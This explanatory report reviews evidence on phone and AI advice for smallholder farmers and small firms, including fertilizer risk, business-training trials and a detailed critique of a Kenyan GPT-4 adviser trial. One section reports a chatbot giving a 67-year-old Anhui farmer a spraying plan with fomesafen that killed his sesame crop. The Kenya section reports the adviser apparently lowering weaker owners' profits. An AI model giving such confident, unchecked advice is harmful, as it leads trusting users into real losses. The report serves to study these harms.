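Advice can be right on average and still lose money for some of the people who follow it. Estimates for East Africa suggest that a 50 kg bag of fertilizer costs about $37 to buy, carry and apply, and earns an average profit of about $8. Suppose the rain fails one year in five and the fertilizer then adds nothing. An average profit of $8 would mean that the farmer gains about $19 in each good year and loses the whole $37 in the bad one.

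A poor farmer can come out ahead over five years by buying fertilizer. But if she buys it on credit and drought comes in the first year, she may have to sell livestock to repay the loan, and she may never buy fertilizer again. A wealthier neighbour who made the same purchase can wait for the next season. This is one reason poorer farmers may be right to ignore advice that would pay on average.

No trial of phone advice appears to have documented losses of this sort, and the best evidence on weather suggests that advice can reduce crop losses. In areas of Odisha short of rain, severe crop loss was 21% less common among farmers with the service. That service sent messages every week, so it could respond to a dry spell, unlike a fertilizer plan that a farmer pays for at sowing.

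### The sesame crop in Anhui

Wrong advice can damage crops in any weather. In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in Chuzhou in eastern China, asked a chatbot how to deal with weeds and insects in his sesame. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news item, identifies the chatbot as Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose assistant. The chatbot gave him a complete plan for spraying the crop from the air with two herbicides and two insecticides. Wu followed it, and by the next day the seedlings on all 150 mu (10 hectares, or 25 acres) were dying.

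One of the herbicides, fomesafen, kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant, as TechSpot's *Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (2026) notes. The fullest account, *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) from the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), adds that farmers can use fomesafen around some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, but that spraying a whole field will kill the crop. A pesticide shop near the farm told the reporter that fomesafen was not for sesame. When Wu asked the chatbot what had gone wrong, it named fomesafen.

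Wu had used the chatbot for more than a year. He doubted it at first, but its advice about spraying and fertilizer kept turning out well, and he gradually stopped questioning it. The conversation had a small-print warning at the top that the AI could be wrong and that users should check its answers, but Wu had never noticed it. The company's customer service said the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet. It also said it would look for the source of the mistake and record his loss.

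Wu's trust is the most worrying part of the case because it suggests that better models may not solve the problem. Suppose users check half of a tool's answers and catch every mistake in those they check. If a better version makes half as many mistakes but users stop checking, they follow just as many bad answers as before.

The case shows that an AI's advice can destroy a crop, but not how often that happens, because newspapers don't report on farmers whose weeds died as planned. Wu also differs from the farmers in most trials. He farmed several times as much land as a typical smallholder, and he used a general chatbot instead of one connected to vetted farming documents.

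In Digital Green's test of 200 pesticide questions, the models seldom contradicted the experts, and most contradictions would not kill a crop. But 200 questions are too few to measure how often rare disasters occur. If a test of *n* answers finds no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or 1.5% for 200 answers. At that rate, a million farmers asking one such question each could suffer up to about 15,000 disasters.

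### Would a trial notice?

No farm trial so far appears to have found that phone or app advice clearly made any group of farmers worse off. In Malawi, most of the gain came from two of the five districts, but there was still a small gain elsewhere. In Uganda, husbands knew less when only their wives saw the video than when they saw it themselves, but this doesn't show that the video harmed them. Telangana farmers who invested less after bad news about the monsoon may have been wise to do so. By contrast, in a trial of an AI adviser for Kenyan business owners, weaker firms did worse.

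This is reassuring only if the trials could have detected such a loss. Suppose that researchers want to know whether advice lowered yields among the poorer half of farmers, and that, as before, the standard deviation of yields is half the mean and the intracluster correlation is 0.07. The smallest loss they would have an 80% chance of detecting is then roughly this:

| Trial | Poorer farmers with and without the service | Smallest detectable loss of yield |
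|---|---|---|
| Odisha, voice messages (farmers in the survey) | 1,300 and 1,300 | 5.5% |
| Nakuru, Farmer.Chat | 750 and 750 | 7.5% |
| Uttar Pradesh, one method of delivery | 220 and 220 | 15% |

Good data from before the trial would lower these figures somewhat, but they would still be large compared with the usual effects of phone advice. If the Odisha service had lowered yields by 2% among the poorer half of farmers and raised them by 5.4% among the rest, the average gain would still have been 1.7%, as the researchers found. They would have had only about a 17% chance of detecting the loss among the poorer half, but about a 75% chance of detecting that the two halves differed.

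Losses like Wu's would be even harder to detect, because they are rare and the victims need not be poor or have anything else in common. Suppose that one farmer in ten loses most of a crop in a normal year, and that an AI adviser's mistakes cause one more in every 200 to do so. That would be 5,000 more farmers in every million. To detect the rise from 10% to 10.5%, a trial would need about 58,000 farmers in each group, even if it randomized farmers individually. The Odisha trial, one of the largest in the field, had fewer than 14,000 in total.

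## Did phone-based business advice help small firms before chatbots?

The main older alternatives to an AI adviser for shopkeepers and tailors are classroom courses and visits from experienced owners. Researchers have measured the effects of both and have also tried cheaper versions by phone. The results give a rough idea of how effective an AI adviser would have to be to improve on them.

### What teachers and mentors achieve

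Only one of the 13 early trials of business courses that McKenzie and Woodruff reviewed in 2013 found a significant effect on profit, according to the World Bank's *Reassessing the evidence for "business training doesn't work"*. Because those trials were small, *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries* (McKenzie, 2021) pooled them with newer ones and found that training raises profits and sales by 5% to 10% on average. The latest update, *Training Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), estimates the gains at 4.7% for sales and 10.7% for profits.

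A typical course costs $177 per person. An owner who earns $100 a month would gain about $10.70 a month (10.7%) from it, so the course would pay for itself in about 17 months if the gain lasted that long. The gain is modest because the average owner takes up only one or two of the 20 or 30 practices a course may teach, such as keeping records or comparing suppliers. The 10.7% figure may overstate the gain from ordinary courses, since researchers often pick the best trainers and supervise them closely.

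Brooks, Donovan and Johnson (2018), in *Mentors or Teachers?*, report a trial with inexperienced women who ran small businesses in Dandora, a poor area on the east side of Nairobi, Kenya. Pairing the women with a successful owner from the same community raised profits by 20% on average. A business class changed some of the women's practices but had no effect on profits. Brooks, Donovan and Johnson conclude that the women lacked local, specific knowledge that a mentor has and a general course does not. A mentor may know, for instance, which nearby wholesaler is cheapest. The gain from mentoring was large at first and faded as mentors and owners stopped meeting.

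According to J-PAL's *Local Mentorship and Business Training to Increase Profits among Microenterprises in Kenya*, the trial had only 372 women. That is too few to detect the usual gain from a class. After looking at the wider evidence, McKenzie and colleagues judge that for the smallest firms, mentoring adds nothing beyond what cheaper classroom training achieves.

Personal consulting has larger effects but costs far more. In Peru, 24 hours of one-to-one consulting cost $1,285 per firm, and group sessions cost $686. Both raised profits by about 24% in firms averaging three workers. One-to-one consulting helped most in firms that were already larger and better run.

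### Recorded calls

Cole, Joshi and Schoar (2024), in *Heuristics on Call*, tested whether teaching a few simple rules by phone could provide some of the benefits of a business course. They recruited 3,849 shop owners in India and 2,096 in the Philippines, most of them women, through lenders that make small loans to poor borrowers. After a half-hour in-person introduction, owners in the treatment group received a three- or four-minute call every week for about five months. Each call was an episode of a soap opera in which a successful businesswoman gave tips, such as keeping shop money separate from household money. Owners answered about three-quarters of the calls.

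The share of recommended practices that owners followed rose from 47% to 49% in the Philippines and by 1 percentage point in India. These increases, of 0.12 and 0.06 standard deviations, are 20% to 40% of the usual effect of classroom training. The researchers detected no effect on sales or profits in either country.

As with cheap messages to farmers, a tiny gain would cover the cost. The airtime in India cost about $2 per owner, and the average owner earned about $78 a week in profit, so a profit increase of less than 0.1% for one year would be enough. The 95% interval for the effect on profit in India runs from a 6.8% fall to a 6.4% rise.

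If profit gains are proportional to changes in business practices, the calls would raise profit by 2% to 4%. The Indian trial would have needed roughly 5 to 20 times as many owners to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

In the Philippines, profits at the larger shops fell by about $7 a week relative to similar shops without the calls, while profits at the smaller shops rose slightly. This is the opposite of the pattern in the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser. But the difference is no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, it did not appear in India, and the researchers had not filed an analysis plan in advance.

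### A course by text message

Mehmood (2024), in *Short Messages Fall Short for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, tested a course of about 150 text messages with 4,701 business owners across Kenya. A simple program sent the lessons in a fixed order, and owners had to reply to get the next one. The course was free and self-paced, and owners could finish it in four to six hours. The comparison group got messages that mentioned their business but gave no advice.

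Only about 30% of the owners offered the course started it, and 8% got through a quarter of it. The average owner covered 7%, or about ten messages. Mehmood had asked 70 social scientists to predict the results, and they expected half the owners to start and the average owner to cover 40%.

Three months after the course began, owners with access to it followed more of the recommended practices, by 0.33 standard deviations. Most of the change came from putting up posters and flyers. Estimated sales were 12% higher and profits 15% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. After twelve months, the course had no effect on knowledge, practices, sales or profits.

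Mehmood argues that the gains faded because owners stopped reading. Much of the early gain may instead have been due to chance, since the three-month survey reached only 307 owners. The estimate of 0.33 standard deviations also seems large for ten short texts. It is nearly three times the effect of the Philippine calls, in which owners heard about 50 minutes of lessons. Mehmood found no effect at twelve months among the 227 owners who answered both surveys, which fits either explanation.

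In interviews, 103 owners in Nairobi said they would pay an average of 50 shillings (about $0.50) for another text course, five times what it costs to send. But most owners never opened the free course, so willingness to pay is weak evidence that people will use one.

### An app against a classroom

One argument for teaching by phone is that it suits women who cannot easily travel or leave their work. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA, 2026) reviewed 22 randomized trials of digital tools for women and listed more flexible use of time among the ways such tools might help. Cassidy, Ebrahim and Ubfal (2024), in *Testing the Promise of Digital Scaling*, tested this argument in Addis Ababa. They gave the same eleven-part business course to some women through a smartphone app and to others in a classroom, and compared both groups with women who got neither. All 2,000 women in the trial had finished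 secondary school, owned or managed a business, and had said they were interested in learning through an app.

Most women in both groups started, but 71% of those offered the classroom course completed at least eight of the eleven parts, compared with 22% of those offered the app. Weekly reminders, small cash lotteries and online discussion groups made little difference. Women often said they had not had time, although the app was supposed to solve that problem. Scheduled classes may help because an owner can tell her family or employees that she has to be somewhere at a set time.

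Even the 22% depended on in-person help. Staff had met the women, installed the app with them and guided them through the first part. When the researchers sent login details to another 228 women without meeting them, about 3% completed eight parts.

The app cost less than the classroom per woman invited ($278 compared with $511) but more per woman who finished (about $1,260 compared with $720), because so few women finished the app. Its cost per woman would fall with more users, since 82% of the total was fixed. Counting only the costs that rise with each extra woman, the app cost about $230 per woman who finished, slightly less than the classroom's cost of about $250.

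Six months later, women in both the classroom and app groups scored 2 percentage points higher on a test of business knowledge, but neither group's practices or profits had changed detectably. Those who attended the classroom course covered about twice as much material as the app users and did no better. However, the estimates don't rule out a profit increase of up to 15%, which is more than the average gain from training.

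### Live lessons online

In *Training microentrepreneurs over Zoom*, Davies, Deffebach and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,208 women with small businesses in Mexico and Guatemala, mostly through Facebook advertisements. They offered 1,513 of the women nine two-hour lessons, taught live by video call over four weeks. The others could study similar material by themselves on a website. Of the women offered live lessons, 61% completed the course, about as many as usually attend in person. Fewer than 7% of the women with the website finished all four of its modules.

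Two months after the lessons began, the women taught live followed 5.4 percentage points more of the recommended practices, an increase as large as a classroom course usually produces. Their sales were 24% higher, but that figure depends heavily on a few successful firms. Removing a particular 1.7% of the sample would turn the gain into a loss.

The gains had disappeared by six months. Some women in the live classes had dropped the new habits, and some in the comparison group had adopted them on their own. Between the two surveys, for example, women from the live classes were 9 percentage points more likely than those in the comparison group to stop keeping a written budget, and 6 points less likely to start. Some women from the classes told interviewers that they had lost their discipline once the lessons ended.

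Live online lessons also saved little money. They cost $50 per woman in Mexico, compared with $62 for the same organization's classroom courses, because most of the cost is staff pay and the online classes were no bigger than the classroom ones. The researchers suggest doubling the class size, which would nearly halve the cost per woman.

### Why so little shows up in profits

| Programme | How much of it owners took in | Business practices | Profit |
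|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls, India | Heard 48% | Up 0.06 s.d. | Down 0.2% (interval −6.8% to +6.4%) |
| Recorded calls, Philippines | Heard just over 60% | Up 0.12 s.d. | Down 4.1% (interval −13.5% to +5.3%) |
| Text course, Kenya | 8% covered a quarter | No effect at 12 months | Down 1.1%, not significant |
| App, Ethiopia | 22% finished | No effect | No detectable effect |
| Classroom, Ethiopia | 71% finished | No effect | No detectable effect |
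| Live online lessons, Mexico and Guatemala | 61% finished | Up 5.4 points at 2 months, no effect at 6 | Up 10% at 2 months, down 10% at 6, neither significant |

Owners mostly finish courses that a teacher gives at a fixed time and abandon those they have to open themselves. The recorded calls, which had no live teacher, are a partial exception. The phone rang at an hour the owner had chosen, and she only had to listen. So part of a live teacher's effect may come from the fixed time.

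Finishing the training is not enough, however, as the Ethiopian classroom training shows. In Guatemala, short training videos for owners of fried-chicken franchises raised sales and profits, but the owners also had online meetings with a consultant, which the researchers who ran the trial thought were crucial, according to Cassidy and colleagues. That fits the Nairobi result, in which the women who gained had someone to talk to about their own business.

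Small gains in profit are also hard to detect, for both researchers and owners. Even with more than 2,000 firms, Davies and colleagues could not reliably detect a gain of 10% to 13%. They interviewed ten owners whose sales and practices had improved a lot after the lessons, and three said the course had not raised their sales. Owners who can't tell whether record-keeping raises their profits have little reason to keep doing it.

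### What a chatbot adds

Unlike these courses, an AI adviser has no syllabus to finish. An owner can ask about her own problem on the day she has it, get an answer in seconds and ask again. That makes it more like a mentor or a consultant, at a tiny fraction of the $1,285 that consulting cost in Peru. Low completion matters less if one good, timely answer helps an owner more than eleven modules would.

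The Indian phone programme let owners record questions for a team of business experts, according to IPA's slides. An early pilot of the programme had no detectable effect. Owners who listened to most of the messages reported better practices and sales, according to IPA's *Rules of Thumb*, but few listened that much, and those who did may have been doing better anyway. An AI adviser answers faster and isn't limited by staffing, but the owner still has to think of a question and remember that the tool is there.

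Like a farmer, a shop owner also has to supply the facts, such as what the shop next door charges. If Brooks, Donovan and Johnson are right that the women did not lack general information, an AI adviser will help only as far as it can turn general knowledge into advice specific to the owner's shop.

The owner then has to choose which advice to follow and carry it out, and even advice fitted to her firm can be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in Ghana in which small tailoring businesses followed consultants' recommendations and their profits fell on average in the short run. The tailors then went back to their old practices. An owner who follows bad advice from a chatbot can also go back to her old practices, provided she notices the loss among the usual ups and downs of her profits.

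## What happened when Kenyan business owners were given an AI adviser?

In 2023, five researchers at American business schools gave half of 640 Kenyan business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the other half a business guide. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke, Solène Delecourt, David Holtz and Rembrand Koning published the trial in the journal *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Their working paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), gives more detail, but its estimates differ slightly from the published ones.

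### Who took part

The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements for a short paid survey, with help from the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organization. The advertisements did not mention AI or training, so AI enthusiasts had no special reason to sign up. Before entering the trial, owners had to complete three surveys between May and August 2023 and pass basic attention checks, which removed people who would probably have dropped out later. Of the 640 who remained, 97% answered every survey.

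The owners were about 26 on average, and 68% were men. Just over half had finished college, and 10% had never attended one. Most commonly, they sold food or clothing or farmed, and the typical owner had been in business for about a year. In the working paper, monthly profits before the trial range from 2,650 shillings (about $15) near the bottom of the sample to more than 55,000 shillings (about $340) near the top.

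The researchers then randomly assigned 322 owners to the adviser and 318 to the guide. They did this separately for men and women and for stronger and weaker firms, so that the two groups would have similar shares of each. The groups were also alike in most other ways. More of the adviser group worked in information technology (14% against 9%) and fewer sold food (24% against 30%), but chance alone would produce a few gaps like these among almost fifty traits.

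### What the adviser did

The adviser ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The researchers wrote a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with every user's messages, and revised it over several months using comments from Kenyan business owners. They did not retrain the model.

The prompt told the model to act as an expert mentor to Kenyan business owners with limited resources. The model had to ask about the business, then offer three to five numbered, practical strategies, with the benefits of each and the steps for carrying it out. Each answer ended by inviting the owner to type a number for more detail or ask something new. The prompt also told the model to use simple language, avoid costly or high-tech solutions and discuss only business. When asked how to raise money, GPT-4 without these instructions might suggest venture capital, while the adviser was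 more likely to suggest family, friends or a *chama*, an informal savings group.

One user ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus and asked how to get ahead of the other stalls. The adviser suggested unusual dishes, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and a cleaner kitchen. The owner typed "3" to choose the loyalty scheme and got five ways to run one. Later, the owner objected that new dishes would push prices beyond what customers could pay, and the adviser suggested cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. The adviser's only information about the stall came from the owner's messages.

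Before they started, owners received a short introduction explaining that no human was writing the replies, that some advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and that they should think carefully about what to follow. It also encouraged them to describe their business in detail and ask follow-up questions. The warning was much clearer than the small print that Wu, the sesame farmer in Anhui, never noticed.

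The comparison group received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, and both groups got regular reminders. The guides served as a placebo, because an offer of help may by itself prompt owners to think harder about their business or to give the survey answers they think researchers want. Earlier trials had found that owners rarely read such material, so the researchers expected the guides themselves to have almost no effect. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

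About 87% of the owners offered the adviser sent it at least one message, compared with 30% who began Mehmood's text course, although the Kenyan owners had already shown they were willing to take part by answering three surveys. Users sent 17 messages on average, but half sent nine or fewer, and many messages were just a number. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* gives the period of access as twelve weeks, so the typical user sent less than one message a week. Even light use could matter, because a single decision such as a price cut can change a small shop's revenue by 10%.

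### How the researchers measured performance

In each of the seven surveys, owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month. They were asked for total profit directly, as de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff recommend, excluding any income they paid themselves. Owners whose businesses had all closed entered zero.

The researchers capped the highest answers at the 99th percentile so that a few very large values would not drive the result. They converted each of the four measures into standard deviations and combined them into one index. They compared the two groups' scores across all four follow-up surveys, adjusting for each owner's scores in the three earlier surveys. Owners answered most of the follow-up surveys between early September and late October. McKenzie recommends repeated surveys when profits vary a lot from month to month.

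The researchers registered their plan on 21 August, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first follow-up survey. It included comparisons between subgroups by earlier business performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. For the performance comparison, they split the sample at the median of the pre-trial index into low performers (below) and high performers (above).

### What they found

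In the follow-up surveys, the adviser group reported an average monthly profit of 25,987 shillings, about 1% more than the comparison group's 25,699. The results were very different when the businesses were split by earlier performance.

| Owners | Published result | p-value | p-value after correction | Estimate in the 2024 working paper (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No detectable effect | 0.32 | 0.32 | +0.05 s.d. (−0.06 to +0.16) |
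| Low performers | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.005 | 0.02 | −0.09 s.d. (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| High performers | Perhaps over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 | +0.19 s.d. (−0.02 to +0.38) |
| Gap between high and low | Over 0.20 s.d. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.27 s.d. (0.06 to 0.48) |

The average effect is uncertain. The working paper's interval, applied to monthly profit, runs from a fall of roughly 7% to a rise of roughly 17%. The gain could therefore be as large as the 10.7% that McKenzie and colleagues estimate for ordinary business training, and the adviser cost only a few dollars per owner. The interval excludes the much larger gains, of up to about 0.4 standard deviations, that other experiments found when AI helped people with set tasks such as writing or customer support.

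The "nearly 10%" loss for weaker owners combines revenue and profit, and their loss of profit alone may have been greater. In the working paper, the adviser lowered their monthly profit by 0.11 standard deviations, which is roughly 3,100 shillings, or 12% of the average monthly profit in the whole comparison group. Weaker owners presumably earned less than that average, so the loss would be a larger share of their own profit.

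The other two registered comparisons, between men and women and between owners who used ChatGPT every week and those who didn't, found no clear difference. The adviser also had no detectable effect on a list of 16 standard business practices, such as record-keeping and checking competitors' prices. Phone courses usually have the opposite result, with small improvements in practices and no detectable effect on profits. Otis and colleagues suggest that a standard list may miss the changes because each owner got advice on a different problem. They attribute the weaker owners' losses to which advice those owners chose to carry out.

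### The loss is better established than the gain

The results for stronger and weaker owners come from splitting the sample, which makes false positives more likely. But the comparison by earlier performance was one of only three that the researchers had registered. They also had reason to expect a different result, since most earlier experiments with AI had found that the weakest workers gained most.

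Otis and colleagues did not correct for running several tests in their February 2024 draft. The published appendix does, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results counted as significant. The procedure ranks the p-values in a family of tests from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. The high performers' gain has the third smallest of four p-values, so its corrected p-value is 0.07 × 4 ÷ 3, or about 0.09. The p-value for the low performers' loss rises to about 0.02, which is still significant. The gap between the two groups is also significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.02 in this family and 0.03 when the researchers correct for the three registered subgroup comparisons instead.

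The gain among high performers is less certain partly because bigger firms' earnings vary much more in shillings. In the working paper, the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved an estimate, is about three times as large for high performers as for low performers. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain among high performers only if the gain were at least about 0.28 standard deviations, and the researchers estimated 0.19.

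The high performers' estimated gain also depends on a few very successful firms. When the researchers capped answers at the 95th percentile instead of the 99th, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 standard deviations and was no longer close to significant. The low performers' loss did not shrink. Otis and colleagues reply that the whole range of results moved up for high performers and down for low performers, so a few outliers can't explain the pattern. That is a fair answer about the direction of the effects, but the size of the gain still varies a lot with the cap.

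The estimated gap between the groups has shrunk from one version of the paper to the next, from 0.27 standard deviations in the 2024 working paper to nearly 0.25 in a later preprint and just over 0.20 in the published article. All three versions use the same owners and surveys, so the changes must come from the analysis. Given the working paper's standard error, the gap would have to be about 0.29 for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even the latest estimate may therefore be too high, as can happen with significant results from small trials.

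Popular accounts tend to leave out this uncertainty. In the published abstract, the researchers write only that high performers "may have benefited". But in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they write that the adviser boosted high performers' revenues and profits by 15%.

### A version of the test with no significant results

The registered plan had four versions of the performance index. Two capped the answers at the 95th or 99th percentile and left them in shillings. The other two applied the same caps and then a "log-like" transformation, which measures roughly proportional changes, so a rise from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings counts about the same as a rise from 50,000 to 100,000.

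In the working paper, the log-like versions gave no significant results. With the cap at the 99th percentile, low performers did 0.10 standard deviations worse and high performers did 0.05 better. These effects had the same signs as before, but chance could easily have produced them. The gap of 0.14 was only slightly larger than its standard error.

Otis and colleagues rely on the versions in shillings and give two reasons. One is that the transformation gives zeros too much weight. Its formula is log(*y* + √(*y*² + 1)), where *y* is the owner's answer. Halving a profit of 10,000 shillings lowers the result by 0.69, while a fall from 10,000 to zero lowers it by 9.9, about 14 times as much. If the researchers entered the same profits in thousands of shillings, the fall to zero would lower the result only about four times as much as halving. A result that depends on the choice of unit is hard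 to trust. Only about 1% of owners reported zero monthly profit in a typical follow-up survey, but those few would strongly affect the estimates.

The researchers' other reason is that they wanted to know how AI changes the gap between stronger and weaker firms, which they think is easier to interpret in shillings than in percentages. This is less convincing, because they report their main results as percentages, and a poor owner probably cares more about losing a tenth of her income than about the gap between her and a richer owner. A Poisson regression would be a cleaner test than either version because it estimates proportional effects and copes better with zeros. The problem with zeros is a good reason to prefer the results in shillings, but anyone who gives all four registered versions equal weight will be less sure that the adviser hurt weaker firms.

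Without the extra adjustments for owners' traits and earlier results, the gap between the groups in the working paper falls just short of significance at the 5% level, but the low performers' loss remains significant.

### Can owners' own reports be trusted?

The results rely on what the owners told the researchers, because nobody checked their accounts. The researchers gave both groups something, used standard questions from earlier studies of small firms, and asked them seven times. Owners with the AI adviser may still have been more eager to please the researchers than owners with the guide, because a free AI adviser is a more impressive gift than a link to a document. But owners who wanted to please would have exaggerated their success, so this bias could help explain the gain among high performers but not the loss that low performers with the adviser reported.

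Better accounting could also explain the loss, but the fall in low performers' reported revenue is evidence against this. The adviser sometimes recommended budgeting and keeping records, and an owner who starts recording every expense may find that her profit is lower than she thought. But better records would normally raise reported revenue, since owners tend to underreport sales.

### Rival firms and other AI tools

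If high performers had taken customers from low performers in the same trial, money could have moved between the two groups without the adviser making anyone better or worse at business. Otis and colleagues think this unlikely because the advertisements drew owners from all over Kenya. About a fifth of the firms, some 130, were in Nairobi, a city of several million, so few of them could have been direct competitors. High performers may still have taken customers from firms outside the trial, which the surveys could not detect. The researchers also warn that the results may not hold if most firms use AI, since giving everyone similar advice could increase price competition.

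The comparison group could not use the adviser, which replied only to phone numbers on the researchers' list, but they could still use ChatGPT. According to the appendix, 36% of all owners and 38% of the comparison group used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. For these owners, the trial measured what a tailored adviser adds to a general chatbot they already used, which may be less than it would add for someone who had never used one.

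In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers write that 80% of the owners had never used ChatGPT or any similar tool. That can't be right if more than a third used it every week. The appendix is the better source because its figure comes from a table of the owners' survey answers.

### Two months, and a young sample

The follow-up lasted about two months. Otis and colleagues note that the whole experiment, including the three months before owners got the adviser, was longer than most earlier experiments on generative AI, but they accept that later effects could differ. Gains from business advice can fade quickly. In Mexico and Guatemala, the gains from live online lessons had disappeared within six months. A loss could also fade if an owner who had cut her prices noticed the damage and raised them again, or it could last if she had spent her savings on advertising and had nothing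 left to buy stock.

The main reason for caution about applying the result to other people is that the owners in the trial were young, mostly male and well educated, and all could read and type well enough to use a chat adviser. The researchers argue that advertising on Facebook gives a more representative sample in Kenya than in many other countries because so many Kenyans use it, but that may be true only of access to Facebook. "Low performer" here means below the median of this group, not necessarily poor by Kenyan standards. The trial can't show whether an older market trader with little schooling would lose more from such a tool, lose less because she would ignore it, or gain from a voice version.

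The trial tested a 2023 model with a fairly short prompt and a five-minute introduction. The researchers suggest that more training for owners or a better prompt might have reduced the harm. Today's models are much stronger, but the harm may persist if it comes mainly from how owners choose among suggestions.

### Ethics and interests

The losses raised an ethical question because the researchers had given some owners a tool that apparently made them poorer. Otis and colleagues write that the negative results gave them pause, but they argue that the trial was justified because nobody knew beforehand whether the adviser would help, owners could stop using it, and it is better to discover harm among a few hundred people than after millions have adopted the tool. A university ethics board had approved the study.

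When the paper came out, Holtz and Otis were paid contractors at OpenAI, which made the model used in the trial. Holtz also held shares in several technology startups, some of which sell AI products, and received a gift from Microsoft in 2023 for research on generative AI. The researchers state that these interests had nothing to do with the study's design or findings. The main result does little to promote OpenAI. The data files are available with the published article, so other economists can check the analysis.

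### Does the trial show that AI advice can work?

Bailey Klinger, who is building a rival AI adviser for small firms, calls the trial strong evidence that "this can work" in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised* (2024), because high performers gained about as much as owners do from traditional training, at about a hundredth of the cost. Klinger compares the adviser to a brainstorming engine, which suits owners who can tell good ideas from bad ones, and warns that some designs may help certain owners and harm others.

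The trial supports Klinger's warning better than it supports the optimism. The high performers' gain is the least certain of the main subgroup results, since it just misses statistical significance and shrinks when the researchers limit the influence of very large answers. The evidence of harm to weaker owners is stronger, though it too is less clear when the outcomes are put on a log-like scale.

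Holtz is also optimistic, describing the adviser in a Columbia Business School article as "just a few tweaks away" from something that would probably help the overwhelming majority of people. He may be right, but the trial tested only one design, so it can't show which tweaks would be enough.

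## Why did the weaker Kenyan firms do worse?

Holtz's "few tweaks" will help weaker owners only if they address whatever made those owners lose money. Otis and colleagues had planned to look for the cause with seven sets of survey questions. These covered the 16 standard business practices, time management, new products, use of technology, how relevant and how good owners found the advice available to them, and how embarrassing they found it to seek advice. The answers showed no consistent pattern. The adviser's effect on time management had a p-value of 0.04, which rose to 0.30 after correction for the seven tests.

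Otis and colleagues then analyzed the 4,810 messages owners sent to the adviser, its replies, and the owners' descriptions in later surveys of what they had changed in their businesses. They call this analysis exploratory, meaning that they were looking for possible explanations rather than testing one they had registered in advance.

### Similar questions, similar advice

Weaker and stronger owners used the adviser in much the same way.

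| | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Sent at least one message | 90% | 86% |
| Messages sent by the typical (median) user | 9 | 8 |
| Average words per question | 13 | 15 |
| Suggestions received by the typical user | 15 | 15 |
| Average words per reply | 168 | 166 |

Two people read all the messages and picked out 1,450 business questions clear enough to classify, which GPT-4 then sorted into ten topics. Low and high performers asked about a similar mix of topics. In the working paper, about 19% of the questions in each group were about new business ideas, though low performers asked somewhat more about farming (18% against 14%) and less about marketing (6% against 9%). One coffee vendor asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who never paid, and a hotel owner asked what to do about items that kept disappearing.

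The researchers also looked for subtler differences. They converted each owner's messages into a list of 3,072 numbers representing their meaning. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell low performers from high performers. On owners left out of the training data, the classifier was right 49.2% of the time using their questions and 48.2% using the adviser's replies. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time.

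### The explanation that the researchers dropped

In an earlier draft of the paper, from February 2024, Otis and colleagues interpreted the same chat logs differently. They concluded that low performers did worse because they asked about harder problems. They scored each question's difficulty by whether its meaning was closer to a sample question from a business in serious trouble or to one from a business with few problems. For example, a shoe seller's message that low demand was bankrupting the shop scored high, while a message from an owner with 20,000 shillings to spend on expansion scored low.

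Low performers' questions were 0.22 standard deviations harder (p = 0.10). Later in 2024, the researchers stopped attributing the gap to question difficulty and argued instead that the two groups chose different suggestions from similar advice. The abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* says only that the gap "does not appear to result from" differences in questions or advice.

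The classifier does not rule out the first explanation. If two groups' questions differ in difficulty by 0.22 standard deviations, and difficulty follows a bell curve in both groups, the best possible guess of which group a question came from, based on difficulty alone, is right only about 54% of the time. The 95% interval for the classifier's accuracy on questions runs from 42% to 58%, so the classifier could easily have missed a difference of that size.

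Harder problems alone would not explain the loss, because the lottery spread failing shoe shops evenly between the adviser and comparison groups. The adviser must have made things worse for owners in trouble, perhaps because advice that suits a growing shop is bad for a failing one.

### What owners did with the advice

Owners in both groups seem to have acted on the advice they read. According to Otis and colleagues, words in the adviser's replies to an owner were 2.8 percentage points more likely than other words to appear in that owner's description of business changes. The chance for other words was about 0.2%. The comparison controls for the words in the owner's own questions, which were the only way the owner's existing plans could have affected the replies.

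Low and high performers described different changes to their businesses. Low performers with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than those without it, 41% of whom did (39% in the working paper). One gave discounts on purchases above 1,000 shillings, and another painted the shop to advertise it. High performers with the adviser used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", than those without it, which suggests their changes were more specific. One got ideas for keeping the power on during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. High performers were also 10 points more likely to mention the AI, while low performers hardly ever did.

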